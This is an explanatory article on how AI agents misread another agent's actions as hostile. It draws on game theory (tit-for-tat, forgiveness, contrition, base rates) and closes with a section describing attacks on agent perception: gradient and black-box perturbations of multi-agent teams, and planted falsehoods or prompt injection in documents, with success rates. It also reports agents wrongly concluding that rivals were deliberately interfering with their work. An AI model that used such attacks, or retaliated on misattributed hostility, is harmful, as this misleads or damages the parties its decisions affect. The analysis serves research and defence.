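# How AI Agents Can Mistake Another Agent's Actions for Hostile Ones

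## What it means to misread an action as hostile

An AI agent is a program, today usually built on a large language model, that carries out a task over many steps by taking actions such as sending messages, placing orders or moving money. Agents that work for different people increasingly deal with one another. *Worse Together* (Paliskara, Namchittai and colleagues, 2026) describes products that let several people's agents fill one shared food order, or that put each person's agent in a common workspace. In these settings, an agent has to judge the other side's intentions. If it mistakes a harmless act or an accident for a deliberate attack and retaliates, it starts a needless conflict.

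Suppose Alder makes electric motors, Birch makes metal castings, and each firm buys the other's product every week. Each uses an AI agent to place its orders and decide whether to release its own goods. The agents order on Monday, and both firms pay in advance for delivery by Friday. One Friday the castings have not arrived, and Alder's agent concludes that Birch has deliberately kept the money without sending them. In fact, Birch's truck has broken down on the motorway.

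### From intention to response

The exchange has five steps: Birch's agent intends something, it does something, some trace of this reaches Alder's agent, Alder's agent forms a view of what Birch intended, and it responds. Theft would be a *defection*, a deliberate act that breaks cooperation and harms the other party. A fault at any of three points in the exchange can make Alder's agent see a defection where there was none.

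The broken truck is an *execution error*, meaning that the actor intended to cooperate but did something harmful instead. *Exact conditions for evolutionary stability in indirect reciprocity under noise* (2025), a mathematical study of reputation-based cooperation, gives a lack of resources as an example of a cause. If an agent means to cooperate with probability χ, and a fraction μ of its attempts fail, it cooperates with probability (1 − μ)χ. So an agent that means to deliver in 98 weeks out of 100, and fails in 5% of its attempts, delivers in about 93. The formula assumes that an agent that means to defect never cooperates by mistake. This is reasonable for the truck example, because a firm that means to withhold its castings is unlikely to ship them by accident. Other models allow errors in both directions. In *Is it Accidental or Intentional?*, Au and Nau (2006) also count accidental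 cooperation by a player who meant to defect as noise.

Now suppose the truck arrived on Thursday, but the scanner at Alder's loading dock failed to log it. This is a *perception error*, in which the observer mistakes a cooperative act for something else. Alder's agent sees only database entries and emails, and works out from them what Birch did. A message correcting the mistake does not help if the agent does not open it. Paliskara and colleagues found that blocking agents from placing a group order until they had read their messages rescued more failed orders than rerunning the task.

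In an *attribution error*, the observer sees the act correctly but is wrong about the intent behind it. For example, the castings really are late, but Alder's agent mistakes the delay for theft. Machine's *Anthropic agents launch "turf wars" and get locked into "conflict loops"* (2026) reports what seems to be the same kind of mistake: Claude agents on a shared computer system concluded that rivals were deliberately interfering with their work. An execution error by one agent can lead another to make an attribution error. The observer's judgment depends heavily on what it assumes about other agents before it has any evidence. The Cooperative AI Foundation's *Agent Properties for Safe Interactions* lists these baseline assumptions, along with skill at judging who deserves trust, among the properties that researchers should test for.

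The same text raises a problem that rarely comes up between human traders. Agents built on language models may pursue their goals so incompetently that an apparent defection has no strategic intention behind it. An observer trying to decide whether the act was theft or an accident may then be wrong either way.

Alder's response is also a separate matter. An agent that misreads 2% of delivery records may accuse nobody because it checks with the supplier first, and one that suspects theft may still send a polite reminder. The rate of reading errors therefore does not show how often an agent infers hostility, and neither rate shows how often it retaliates.

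### The prisoner's dilemma and tit-for-tat

Game theorists model this kind of trade with the prisoner's dilemma, in which two players each choose whether to cooperate or defect. *The Morality and Practicality of Tit for Tat* gives the payoffs that the political scientist Robert Axelrod used in his computer tournaments: 3 points each if both cooperate, 1 each if both defect, and 5 for a lone defector, whose partner gets 0. If Birch delivers, Alder gets 3 by delivering and 5 by keeping its motors. If Birch does not, Alder gets 0 by delivering and 1 by keeping them. Alder does better by defecting either way, and so does Birch, yet if both defect, each gets 1 instead of the 3 they would get if both cooperated. Repeating the game can make cooperation worthwhile, because each side can reward or punish this week what the other did last week. The simplest such strategy is tit-for-tat, which cooperates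 in the first round and then copies the other player's previous move. It won both of Axelrod's tournaments, though the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Prisoner's Dilemma* (1997) notes that it came fourteenth out of fifty in a later, similar tournament.

Tit-for-tat responds to the observed move without any inference about intent, so it punishes harm caused by a broken truck exactly as it punishes a theft. When two players both use it, a single slip can set off a long run of reprisals.

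Rand, Fudenberg and Dreber (2015), in *It's the thought that counts*, found that people cooperated more when they could see what the other side meant to do. Volunteers played a repeated prisoner's dilemma in which a computer flipped each intended move to its opposite with probability 1/8. Some players saw only the resulting move, while others also saw the move their partner had chosen. Seeing the choice raised cooperation to the level that players reached with no errors, and more than two thirds of those who saw it used strategies that ignored the outcome. However, where the payoff from cooperating was low, about 15% of players punished accidental defections too. The experiment removed attribution error by showing the intention with certainty, which no real trading partner can count on. Still, it suggests that much of the damage from execution errors comes from the other side's uncertainty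 about what was intended. The finding doesn't apply to the faulty scanner, where Alder's agent is wrong about the act itself.

### How the literature on multi-agent risk treats conflict

*Multi-Agent Risks from Advanced AI* (Hammond, Chan and colleagues, 2025) surveys what can go wrong between AI agents and sorts the failures into miscoordination, where agents with the same goal fail to work together; collusion, where agents cooperate when they should not; and conflict. It defines conflict as any outcome, among agents whose interests partly overlap, where one agent could be made better off without making another worse off.

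This definition is broad, and no one has to be hostile for it to apply. If Alder and Birch both stop delivering because of a misunderstanding, they are in conflict, because they get 1 point each when they could have had 3 each. Oddly, a successful theft that Alder never answers doesn't count as conflict, because no other outcome would leave Alder better off without reducing Birch's 5 points. This is convenient here because it focuses the definition on the mutual loss that follows a mistaken reprisal.

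Hammond and colleagues explain conflict mostly by incentives. Agents have selfish reasons to defect, hold private information, and cannot credibly promise to behave. They discuss the causes of misperception under network effects, unstable dynamics, commitment problems and security, rather than under a heading of its own. They also allow that a sufficiently robust AI system that takes in a lot of information and accurately reports its own uncertainty might make fewer of the errors of judgement that worsen human conflicts.

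### False alarms, misses and base rates

Alder's agent can make a *false alarm*, by reading a cooperative or accidental act as defection, or a *miss*, by failing to notice a real defection. It can usually reduce one kind of error only by increasing the other. If it waits three weeks before concluding that there was a theft, it will excuse nearly every delay caused by a broken truck, but it will also give a real thief a three-week head start. Never retaliating wouldn't solve the problem, since, as Hammond and colleagues acknowledge, a willingness to punish defectors is often what keeps cooperation going.

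How much to trust an alarm also depends on the *base rate*, which is how often the other party really defects. Suppose that suppliers steal in 10 of every 1,000 deliveries, and that the agent catches 9 of the 10 thefts but also raises a false alarm on 5% of the 990 honest deliveries. It then raises about 50 false alarms and 9 true ones, so an alarm is right only about 15% of the time. If suppliers stole in 100 of every 1,000 deliveries, an agent with the same error rates would be right two times out of three. An agent that performs well in a test where theft is common may therefore accuse mostly innocent partners in a market where theft is rare.

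### Four sources of error in AI systems

A human buyer who wrongly accuses a supplier of theft may be afraid of a loss, tired at the end of a shift, or prejudiced against the supplier. Software doesn't get tired, but prejudice is harder to rule out, because models learn from human writing and, as Hammond and colleagues point out, can pick up human biases from it, including the belief that one side's gain must be the other's loss. AI agents also make mistakes that are unique to them, or that take a different form in them than in people.

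**Adversarial inputs** are data that someone has altered or planted to make a model err. For example, a competitor of Birch might hide a sentence in a shipping document saying that Birch resells castings its customers have already paid for. Alder's agent reads the document and treats the sentence as fact. This is *prompt injection*, an adversarial input made of text. Unlike fear and fatigue, which come from within, an adversarial input comes from an outsider who chooses the victim and the moment. Swindlers do the same to people, but on a smaller scale. Hammond and colleagues describe work by Gu and colleagues in which one doctored image spread malicious instructions through a network of up to a million agents, in a number of steps that grew only with the logarithm of the network's size.

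**Hallucinated and misparsed observations** can occur without an adversary. In a hallucinated observation, the model reports something that its inputs do not contain, as when Alder's agent cites a nonexistent email in which Birch refuses to deliver. In a misparsed observation, the model or its software misreads a correct input. If it reads a due date of 04/12, meaning 4 December, as 12 April, the castings look months overdue. A tired clerk makes similar mistakes, but a supervisor can see that the clerk is tired, whereas a model can state an invention as fluently as an accurate report. Paliskara and colleagues saw agents make unsupported claims about other people in simulated everyday tasks, though the frequency varied considerably by model and setting.

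**Distribution shift** is a difference between the situations a model was trained or tested on and those it meets in use. Perhaps Alder's agent was trained on domestic deliveries, which arrived within two days or never. Birch then moves its foundry overseas, every shipment spends three weeks at sea, and the agent treats each one as a theft. It would accuse any supplier whose goods came by ship, so it isn't prejudiced against Birch. Hammond and colleagues argue that other agents are a major source of such shifts because they keep adapting. In one experiment, they trained one model to follow American driving rules by pulling over to the right for an ambulance, and another to follow Indian rules by pulling over to the left. Together the two failed to clear a path in 31 of 40 simulations, compared with 2 of 40 for models without the special training. Each model was following the rules it had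 learned but would have looked obstructive to the other.

**Correlated errors** are errors that several models make on the same cases more often than chance would produce. The extreme case is *copies*, which are separate running instances of the same model. Suppose Alder's agent asks a second agent to check its suspicion, a credit agency's agent looks at the same delivery record, and all three are copies. If the record is ambiguous in a way that misleads the model, one mistake will look like three independent findings. Copies can make the same mistake without communicating, whereas panic and prejudice mostly spread from person to person. Hammond and colleagues expect the problem to be common, because cutting-edge models cost so much to train that a few of them are likely to power many agents. Developers already have agents check one another's work. In a 2026 experiment, the AI company Anthropic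 gave 45 agents the same prompt to look for software vulnerabilities and asked them to review each other's findings.

### When nobody can call the response back

The harm a false alarm does depends on how the agent responds. Alder's agent could ask Birch where the castings are, or hold back next week's motors. The contract might also let it automatically seize Birch's deposit and report Birch as a fraud to every other buyer at midnight on Friday. If the truck arrives on Monday, asking will have taken only one message, and Alder can still release the motors. But a fraud report would already be out, and other firms' agents may have acted on it. Many false alarms would resolve themselves if the agent waited before responding.

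It can also make the false alarm look correct. Birch's agent finds its deposit gone, sees no reason for it, and stops delivering. From then on, Alder's agent observes real defections, which seem to confirm its original suspicion.

People have a reason to let machines retaliate automatically. A threat deters only if the other side believes it, and Hammond and colleagues note that some threats may be believable only to the extent that no human can stop them. Their main example is Perimeter, the Soviet system known as Dead Hand, which was built to guarantee a nuclear launch if the country's leaders were unable to act. Once it was triggered, people would have had little chance to override it, even if the trigger was a mistake.

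Giving a person a veto is only a limited safeguard against such mistakes. During the 2003 invasion of Iraq, an automated American missile defence system shot down a British plane and killed both people on board. According to Hammond and colleagues, the operators had one minute to override the system and chose to trust it.

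## What game theory says a misreading costs

Suppose Alder's and Birch's agents both play tit-for-tat, and both firms deliver every week until the scanner at Alder's loading dock fails to log a crate of castings. The next week, Alder's agent copies the apparent theft by withholding the motors. Birch's agent saw nothing wrong, so it delivers. The week after that, Birch copies Alder's reprisal while Alder copies Birch's delivery. The two firms keep taking turns punishing each other until there is another mistake. In *Evolution and the Theory of Games*, Geritz (2011) presents this pattern as a weakness of tit-for-tat. Each firm now gets 5 points one week and 0 the next, an average of 2.5 a week, down from 3 when both delivered.

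Another mistake can end the feud or make it worse. If the firm that just received nothing fails to notice, both firms deliver the following week and cooperation resumes. If the firm that withheld its goods misreads its partner's delivery as a theft, both firms withhold from then on and get 1 point each a week until one of them makes another mistake.

### The long-run cost under tit-for-tat

Let a be the rate of false alarms and b the rate of misses, and suppose for now that they are equal. Any week has one of four outcomes: both firms deliver, only Alder does, only Birch does, or neither does. Tit-for-tat swaps the two firms' moves from one week to the next, and a mistake flips one of them. Because a and b are equal, neither the swaps nor the mistakes favour any outcome, so in the long run each occurs in a quarter of the weeks. The average payoff is (3 + 0 + 5 + 1)/4 = 2.25, a quarter less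 than under steady cooperation. Boerlijst, Nowak and Sigmund (1997), in *Equal Pay for all Prisoners / The Logic of Contrition*, find the same average for errors in carrying out a move.

The error rate does not affect the eventual score. A pair of agents that misreads one delivery in a million eventually gets the same 2.25 points as a pair that misreads one in ten. *The Optimal Level of Generosity in a Selfish, Uncertain Environment* (Molander, 1985) had already found that tit-for-tat's performance deteriorates drastically even at arbitrarily low levels of noise.

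How quickly the firms approach this long-run result depends on the error rate, a. If both start by cooperating, the chance that a given firm delivers after n weeks is 1/2 + 1/2 × (1 − 2a)^n. With a 1% error rate, that chance falls to 67% after a year of weekly trade. With a 0.1% rate, it is still 95% after a year and takes about ten years to fall to 67%. A low error rate delays the decline, so the long-run result should mainly worry those whose agents deal with each other very often.

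### Forgiving some of the time

The simplest repair is generous tit-for-tat, which always returns cooperation but lets a perceived defection pass with some probability g. To see what this achieves, let x be the share of weeks in which each firm delivers in the long run. After a week in which its partner delivered, a firm withholds only if it raises a false alarm and doesn't forgive it, which has probability a(1 − g). After a week in which its partner withheld, it delivers if it misses the defection, or if it sees the defection and forgives it. Call this second probability q, so that q = b + (1 − b)g. In the long run firms must stop delivering as often as they start again, which means that x × a(1 − g) = (1 − x) × q. Therefore

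x = q / (q + a(1 − g)).

With g = 0 this is plain tit-for-tat, and x = b/(a + b), which is one half when the two rates are equal. If the agents raise false alarms 1% of the time but miss only 0.1% of defections, x falls to 9%. Detecting more defections makes the outcome worse here, because two tit-for-tat players can stop retaliating only when one of them misses a defection.

A little forgiveness helps a lot. The table uses a = b = 1% and also shows how a generous player does against a thief, a partner that defects every week.

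| Chance of forgiving (g) | Weeks in which each firm delivers | Points per week for each firm | Points for a thief | Points for the thief's victim |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 50% | 2.25 | 1.04 | 0.99 |
| 1/10 | 92% | 2.92 | 1.44 | 0.89 |
| 1/3 | 98% | 2.98 | 2.36 | 0.66 |
| 1/2 | 99% | 2.99 | 3.02 | 0.50 |

If an agent forgives half of all defections, a partner who steals every week earns slightly more than one who trades honestly. If it forgives a third, it scores about a third of a point a week less against a thief than it would with tit-for-tat, but the thief would still earn more by cooperating.

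The figure of 1/3 goes back to the mathematicians Martin Nowak and Karl Sigmund. In 1992 they ran a simulation in which 99 random strategies competed with a near copy of tit-for-tat that they had added, and successful strategies spread at the expense of the others. A strategy close to constant defection took the lead, then the near copy of tit-for-tat overtook it, and much later a strategy that forgave about a third of defections won. According to *Multi-Agent Learning of Reactive Strategies in Iterated Games* (Wolfe and Plotkin, 2026), this happened only occasionally in Nowak and Sigmund's simulations, and populations usually ended up in unconditional defection.

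egttools, a software library for evolutionary game theory, calculates g from the payoffs as the smaller of two limits, which are 1/3 and 1/2 for Axelrod's payoffs. The first limit applies to a partner tempted to steal once. The partner gains 2 points this week (5 instead of 3), then loses 3 points next week (0 instead of 3) if the victim retaliates. The victim retaliates with probability 1 − g, so the partner gains nothing overall as long as 3(1 − g) is at least 2. The second limit applies to a partner tempted to steal every week, who would earn 5g + (1 − g) on average, which is less than 3 as long as g is below 1/2.

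The limit would therefore differ in a market with different payoffs. If a lone defector gets 5.5 points, as in one set of simulations by Boerlijst and colleagues, the limit is only g = 1/6, and cooperation at a 1% error rate falls to 95%. If a lone defector gets 3.5 points, the limit is g = 0.8.

Perception errors also reduce how much a player can safely forgive, even though players who misread each other more often need more forgiveness. Wolfe and Plotkin study a simpler version of the game, in which cooperating has a cost for the player and gives the partner a larger benefit. They show that cooperating is worthwhile only if the partner is more likely to cooperate after a cooperation than after a defection, and the difference between the two probabilities exceeds the ratio of the cost to the benefit. For a generous tit-for-tat player, this difference is (1 − g)(1 − a − b), where g is the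 share of perceived defections it forgives and a and b are the rates of the two kinds of perception error. Suppose the ratio is 1/2. If a and b are both 1%, the player can forgive up to 49% of the defections it sees before it becomes worth exploiting. This limit falls to 37.5% if both error rates are 10%, and to zero if both are 25%.

Agents may not learn to be generous, either. Wolfe and Plotkin simulated 2,500 learners, each repeatedly adjusting its strategy in whichever direction most improved its payoff against the rest. Forgiveness collapsed first in every population. When all the learners adjusted at the same rate, the population settled on constant defection. When their rates varied, it settled on generous tit-for-tat, because slow learners were still returning cooperation after forgiveness had collapsed, which made cooperating worthwhile for everyone else. Either way, the population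 went through a period of punishing nearly every defection, which is when a misreading does the most harm.

### Contrition, and why it fails here

Forgiveness treats partners who defect on purpose the same as those who defect by accident. In 1986 the economist Robert Sugden proposed a more discriminating strategy, now known as contrite tit-for-tat. As Boerlijst and colleagues describe it, each player is in either good or bad standing. A player that cooperates is in good standing. A player that defects falls into bad standing, unless it was in good standing and its partner was in bad standing, in which case the defection counts as a justified reprisal. A player using the strategy defects whenever such a reprisal is justified and otherwise cooperates.

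This works well when Birch's truck breaks down. Birch knows that it failed to deliver and has lost its good standing, so the next week it delivers and accepts that Alder will withhold the motors. Alder's reprisal is justified, so Alder keeps its good standing. In the third week both deliver, and the retaliation ends. In the long run, two contrite players who make only execution errors get close to the full 3 points.

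In *How to Cope with Noise in the Iterated Prisoner's Dilemma* (1995), Wu and Axelrod used tournaments, simulations and theory to compare generous and contrite versions of tit-for-tat. The generous version was highly effective against players who had not adapted to noise, while the contrite version restored cooperation faster among players who had. In *Mistakes allow evolutionary stability in the repeated prisoner's dilemma game* (1989), Robert Boyd proved that when players make mistakes, both a modified tit-for-tat and unconditional defection can resist invasion by any other strategy.

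Contrition depends on both players agreeing about who is at fault. They agree after an execution error, because the player who made the mistake knows it, but not after a perception error. The table below applies a worked example by Boerlijst and colleagues to the faulty scanner.

| Week | Alder | Birch | How Alder sees it | How Birch sees it |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | delivers | delivers, but the scanner fails | Birch stole | both cooperated |
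| 2 | withholds | delivers | Alder's reprisal was justified | Alder stole |
| 3 | delivers | withholds | Birch stole | Birch's reprisal was justified |
| 4 | withholds | delivers | Alder's reprisal was justified | Alder stole |

Each firm sees its own reprisals as deserved and the other's as new offences, so neither ever thinks it is at fault. They take turns retaliating, exactly as two plain tit-for-tat players would, and earn 2.5 points each.

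Boerlijst and colleagues find that a third strategy, Pavlov, recovers from both kinds of error. It cooperates if and only if the two players made the same move in the previous round, so neither player has to work out who started the conflict. After the scanner fails, Alder withholds and Birch delivers. Their moves differed, so both withhold the next week. Now their moves match, so both deliver again.

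The drawback is that Pavlov cooperates every other week with a thief that always defects. The thief earns 5 and 1 points alternately, an average of 3, which is the same as honest trade earns under Axelrod's payoffs. Boerlijst and colleagues find that Pavlov is stable only when the temptation payoff is lower than Axelrod's 5 points. Adding some generosity remains the safer choice in a market that may contain thieves.

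A program could also try to judge each odd move individually. *Accident or Intention*, by Au and Nau, presents a technique called symbolic noise detection for telling whether an anomaly in the other player's behaviour is deliberate. It deals more directly with execution errors than with faulty scanners.

### When retaliation cannot be undone

All of these repairs work only if the agents can return to cooperating. If Alder's agent has reported Birch as a fraud to every buyer in the industry, forgiving Birch the following week achieves very little. The closest equivalent in the prisoner's dilemma is the GRIM strategy, which cooperates until the first defection and then defects in every later round.

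A single false alarm at any point in the relationship is enough to set off such a response. If each interaction carries an independent chance a of a false alarm, the chance of at least one in n interactions is 1 − (1 − a)^n. With a = 0.1% and n = 1,000, this is 63%. If both agents can set off the irrevocable response, there are 2,000 opportunities for error, and the chance rises to 86%.

Alder and Birch would take 19 years to complete a thousand weekly deliveries, while two agents that trade once a minute would complete a thousand trades in 17 hours. To keep the chance of a false alarm below 5% over a thousand interactions, an agent would need an error rate of about 1 in 20,000. This assumes that errors are independent, which is probably too pessimistic for a single agent. A model that misreads one supplier's paperwork may do so repeatedly, and at the same average error rate, clustered errors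 affect fewer relationships, though they affect each of those more often.

### How sure an agent should be before it retaliates

An agent can avoid some of this damage by accounting for the base rate. If suppliers steal 0.5% of deliveries, and Alder's agent catches 95% of thefts and raises a false alarm on 1% of honest deliveries, 10,000 deliveries produce on average 47.5 true alarms and 99.5 false ones. Only about 32% of alarms are therefore true.

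Catching every theft would raise the figure only to 33%. Cutting false alarms to 0.1% would raise it to 83%. If a second observer with the same error rates also sounded the alarm, the figure would rise to 98%, but only if the two observers' errors were independent, which is a poor assumption for copies of one model.

Whether 32% is enough depends on what the two possible mistakes cost. Let F be the loss from retaliating against an innocent partner, and M the loss from letting a real defection pass. If p is the probability that the defection was real, retaliating wrongly costs (1 − p)F on average, and holding back wrongly costs pM. Retaliation pays when pM is greater than (1 − p)F, which means when

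p > F / (F + M).

This threshold, written here in terms of costs, comes from the model of international conflict in *Mistrust, misperception, and misunderstanding* (Acemoglu and Wolitzky, 2024).

Suppose letting a theft pass would cost Alder £10,000, wrongly seizing Birch's deposit would cost £40,000 in lost future trade, and wrongly holding back a week's motors would cost £2,000. If either response would prevent the £10,000 loss, Alder should be 80% sure before it seizes the deposit but only 17% sure before it holds back the motors. A 32% alarm is therefore high enough to justify holding back the motors but far too low to justify seizing the deposit. Anything that makes a response harder to undo raises F and therefore the threshold.

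The calculation also assumes that the agent knows its own error rates. An agent that believes its false alarm rate is 0.1% when it is really 1% will treat an alarm that has a 32% chance of being right as if it had an 83% chance, and seize the deposit. An agent that knows its readings are very unreliable would ignore most of its alarms. Acemoglu and Wolitzky note that moderately reliable signals can therefore be the most dangerous, because they are accurate enough for a player to act on but still wrong fairly often.

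The base rate can also change, because potential thieves can respond to how the agent behaves. Acemoglu and Wolitzky analyse a deterrence game in which an attacker wants to attack if it can avoid retaliation, and a defender wants to retaliate only against real attacks. If the attacker never attacked, the defender would ignore every alarm as an error, which would make attacking safe. But constant attacks would always bring retaliation, so they wouldn't be worthwhile either. The attacker therefore attacks just often enough to leave the defender undecided about whether to believe an alarm. With the 80% threshold above, no misses and a 1% false alarm rate, it attacks 3.8% of the time. If the false alarm rate doubles to 2%, it attacks 7.4% of the time.

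The defender also retaliates more often when it makes more errors. Those errors subject a peaceful partner to more undeserved retaliation, so peace is worth less to the partner. To deter it from attacking, the defender must be more likely to punish real attacks. In this game, a defender's errors produce real hostility as well as imagined hostility.

When there are several suspects, blaming the wrong one can be worse than missing the attack altogether. Both mistakes leave the real attacker unpunished. But Acemoglu and Wolitzky explain that a defender that knows it sometimes blames the wrong party will also hesitate when the evidence points to the party it tends to blame, so that party can attack more freely too.

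### Mistrust, misperception and misunderstanding

The two economists use three similar words for different kinds of uncertainty. *Mistrust* is uncertainty about what the other side wants or can do, such as Alder's doubt about whether Birch is an honest firm. *Misperception* is imperfect observation of what the other side did, as with the faulty scanner. It also includes some execution errors, such as their example of an Athenian commander who acts more aggressively than his leaders wished. *Misunderstanding* is uncertainty about what the other side has seen, or how far it now trusts you. Birch has this problem if it doesn't know that Alder's database shows no delivery.

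Acemoglu and Wolitzky combine the three in a game. Normal players prefer peace as long as the other side is peaceful, so unlike in the prisoner's dilemma, they have no incentive to exploit a cooperative partner. A few bad players are always hostile. The two sides take turns moving first, and the second player has a small chance of mistaking a peaceful first move for a hostile one. Two normal players therefore end up in lasting conflict only by mistake.

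If both players can see every misperception, they eventually reach peace. When Alder misreads Birch and turns hostile, Birch knows why, so it doesn't take the hostility as evidence that Alder is bad. Birch keeps making peaceful moves until Alder sees one correctly.

If misperceptions are private, a single one at the start can cause permanent conflict. Suppose that 5% of players are bad and the chance of misperception is 1%. Birch makes a peaceful first move, but Alder sees a hostile one. By Bayes' rule, Alder's estimate that Birch is bad rises from 5% to 84%. When it is Alder's turn to move first, Alder makes a hostile move. Alder may have misread Birch's move, or Birch may have misread Alder's, but both are unlikely, so Birch's estimate that Alder is bad rises to 73%. If that is too high for Birch to risk another peaceful move, Birch turns hostile too. Alder learns nothing from this, since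 a normal Birch would now act the same as a bad one, and neither side ever makes the peaceful move that would correct the other's mistake.

Some of this severity comes from the model's assumptions. The players care only about the current round, so they never try a peaceful move to improve later relations. Another assumption works in the opposite direction, making established partners safer from suspicion than they would be in reality. Bad players never make a peaceful move, so a player who has correctly seen one peaceful act can be sure that the other side is normal. Real thieves can deliver honestly for months before they steal, so a trading partner who knows this cannot be as sure.

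Conflict comes and goes when players have short memories. Acemoglu and Wolitzky consider players who know only how the other side acted in the most recent exchange, as when each generation of a group inherits a quarrel without knowing how it began. At first, being in conflict is strong evidence that the other side is bad. That evidence weakens the longer the two groups have dealt with each other, because there have been more chances for an accident to start the conflict. Eventually one side tries peace again, and peace lasts until the next misperception. Acemoglu and Wolitzky compare this with Colombia, where the Liberal and Conservative parties fought a series of civil wars from 1851 onwards. After the murder of a Liberal leader in 1948, the Conservatives took rioting in Bogotá for a Liberal move against them, and their reaction led to a much larger war.

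In this version of the game, making misperceptions rarer helps little. Suppose 5% of players are still bad, and a player tries peace again once it thinks the other side is more likely normal than bad. With a 1% chance of misperception, the two sides try again every 6 rounds. With a 0.1% chance, they wait 55 rounds, because an apparent attack is much stronger evidence of bad intent. So the share of rounds in which one side believes it has seen a hostile move falls only from 3.4% to 2.8%. Acemoglu and Wolitzky prove that this share never goes to zero, however rare misperceptions become, unless mistrust falls too.

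This contradicts the political scientist Andrew Kydd, who predicted that conflicts between two well-meaning sides would be a small part of all conflicts, especially as information improved. His model covered a single encounter, and his result holds there. When the sides deal with each other repeatedly and have short memories, better information makes accidental conflicts less frequent but longer.

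Acemoglu and Wolitzky suggest that leaders can sometimes end a cycle of conflict sooner by looking further ahead than others do, or by choosing a conspicuous act that is hard to misread. Their example is Nelson Mandela, who wore the Springbok jersey at the 1995 Rugby World Cup, when the team was still a symbol of apartheid to many South Africans.

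## Attack experiments on what an agent sees

The scanner at Alder's loading dock has so far failed by chance, but an attacker could make it fail on purpose and choose the day and partner for which the failure would do the most damage.

### How an attacker finds a damaging change

A model turns an observation x, which is a list of numbers, into an output such as the probability that Birch stole the castings. The attacker adds a change δ to the observation, and keeps it small so that nobody notices. Andam, Bentahar and Hedabou (2025), in *Constrained Black-Box Attacks Against Cooperative Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning*, write this as a constrained maximisation:

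choose δ to maximise J(x + δ, y), subject to |δᵢ| ≤ ε for every i.

Here y is the correct answer, J measures how wrong the model's output is, and ε is the budget, the most that any single number may change. The attacker can also look for the smallest budget that is enough to change the output from "delivered" to "stolen". Certified robustness, a defence discussed later, is a proof that no change within a given budget can alter the output in this way.

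A common method is projected gradient descent. For each number in the observation, the attacker works out whether raising or lowering it would make the output more wrong. The attacker then moves every number slightly in the harmful direction, trims any change that exceeds the budget, and repeats.

Small changes to what an agent sees can be enough to change its judgment because they all push the same way. Suppose Alder's agent judges a delivery from 100 sensor readings. It multiplies each reading by a weight of +0.3 or −0.3, adds up the results, and reports a theft if the total is above zero. An honest delivery scores −2. An attacker who shifts every reading by 0.1 in whichever direction raises the total adds 100 × 0.3 × 0.1 = 3, bringing the total to +1, so the agent reports a theft. Random errors of the same size would mostly cancel out, typically moving the total by only about 0.3. An agent's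 error rate under ordinary noise is therefore a poor guide to its error rate under attack.

A third firm, Cedar, competes with Birch and wants Alder to stop buying from it. Birch has delivered, and x is the true record of the delivery. Cedar looks for the change δ that maximises p(x + δ), the probability that Alder's agent assigns to deliberate theft. With the costs in the last section, 17% is enough for Alder to hold back its motors and 80% is enough for it to seize Birch's deposit, so Cedar doesn't need to bring p close to 1. Cedar may also need to succeed only once, since a single misreading can start a feud between two tit-for-tat players.

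### Teams of learning agents

Most experiments with small numerical changes attack teams of agents that learned to work together by reinforcement learning, in which a program learns by trial and error to earn a numerical reward. *On the Robustness of Cooperative Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning* (Lin, Dzeparoska and colleagues, 2020) describes an early attack on a team that fought battles in the video game StarCraft II. The researchers altered what only one member saw. They first trained a program to find which of that member's actions would hurt the team most, and then changed the member's observations until it chose those actions.

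Each observation consisted of 96 numbers between −1 and 1. The changes added up to 8.3 on average, or about 0.09 per number if spread evenly, although the method concentrates them on the numbers that matter most. The team's win rate fell from 98.9% to zero, and its reward fell from 20 to 9.4. This was a white-box attack, meaning the attacker could read the victim's internal parameters and calculate the harmful direction exactly.

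Andam and colleagues show that an attacker can succeed with much less information. Their main attack needs only the agents' observations. Teammates in the same scene see related things, so the attacker trains a network to predict each agent's observation from the others', then searches for changes to the observations that make those predictions as wrong as possible. In StarCraft, where teams do well by concentrating fire on the weakest enemy, the attack may make each member see a different enemy as the weakest. Their second attack doesn't read the observations, and instead pushes each agent's observation in a direction perpendicular to the directions used for the other agents.

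They tested both attacks on 22 tasks from StarCraft, a foraging game and a simulated robot warehouse. The first attack was nearly as effective as a white-box attack in two of the StarCraft tasks, and could work with as few as 1,000 steps of recorded play. The second was often effective in the other two environments but struggled to beat random noise in three StarCraft tasks. With a budget of 0.2, the first attack doubled the time the team took to finish a foraging task in which all the agents had to act together. An attack like this would give each side a different version of events, and contrite tit-for-tat fails when the two sides disagree about what happened.

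An owner who watches only a team's reward may miss the damage from an attack. Zhu, Jiang and Kong (2026), in *Vulnerability Analysis for Safe Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning*, attacked teams of agents that had learned to earn reward while staying within safety limits. In a simulated robot-hand task, they shifted the observations of three of the six agents by up to 0.06. The safety cost, which measures violations of the limits, rose from 0 to 21.4, while the reward rose slightly, from 618.7 to 626.6. The researchers also proved an upper bound on the immediate rise in safety cost. This bound doubles when the perturbation doubles in size, but quadruples when the number of attacked agents doubles.

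Preparing a team for one kind of disturbance may not protect it from another. For *Empirical Study on Robustness and Resilience in Cooperative Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning*, Li, Mao and colleagues (2025) ran 82,620 experiments on 18 tasks involving robot hands, drones, traffic control and power grids. They altered either every agent's observations, with a budget of 0.1, or one agent's, with a budget of 0.2, and also disturbed the agents' actions and surroundings. Teams that coped with disturbed actions could still fail when their observations changed, and those that coped with small changes to every agent's observations could fail after a large change to one agent's. Teams whose members all used the same learned policy often did worse, which suggests that copies of a language model may share a similar weakness.

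All these studies measure an attack by its effect on the team's performance. The teammates share a goal, so none of them has to decide whether another is hostile, and a lost battle shows only that an agent acted on false information. The win rate of zero in Lin and colleagues' study therefore can't be used to estimate how often an agent would wrongly judge another to be hostile.

### Attacks made of text

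Agents built on language models mostly read text, where shifting every number by 0.1 has no meaning. An attacker is instead limited by where they can write and how many attempts they can make before someone notices. Cedar might control one comment field in a shipping document or be able to forge an email from Birch. If Cedar can see how the target agent reacts, it can revise the wording and try again, which is the same kind of search as before, but over sentences.

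A planted text can order the agent to do something, such as release a payment, or it can state a falsehood, such as that Birch has resold the castings. Developers train models to follow the user's instructions and disregard orders that turn up in documents. This training probably helps less against falsehoods, because the agent is supposed to take facts from documents.

*When the Spec Sheet Lies* (2026), the experiment closest to Cedar's position, tested text planted in industrial documents that models had to use for jobs such as procurement, customs classification and quality control. The attacks succeeded in 65.1% of 3,000 trials. Falsification was the most successful type of attack in every job, and worked 74% of the time in procurement and 97% in predictive maintenance. Attempts to extract data or break the output format worked 61–71% of the time. A model that repeats a false specification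 hasn't accused anyone, but the same weakness would lead it to accept a false delivery record.

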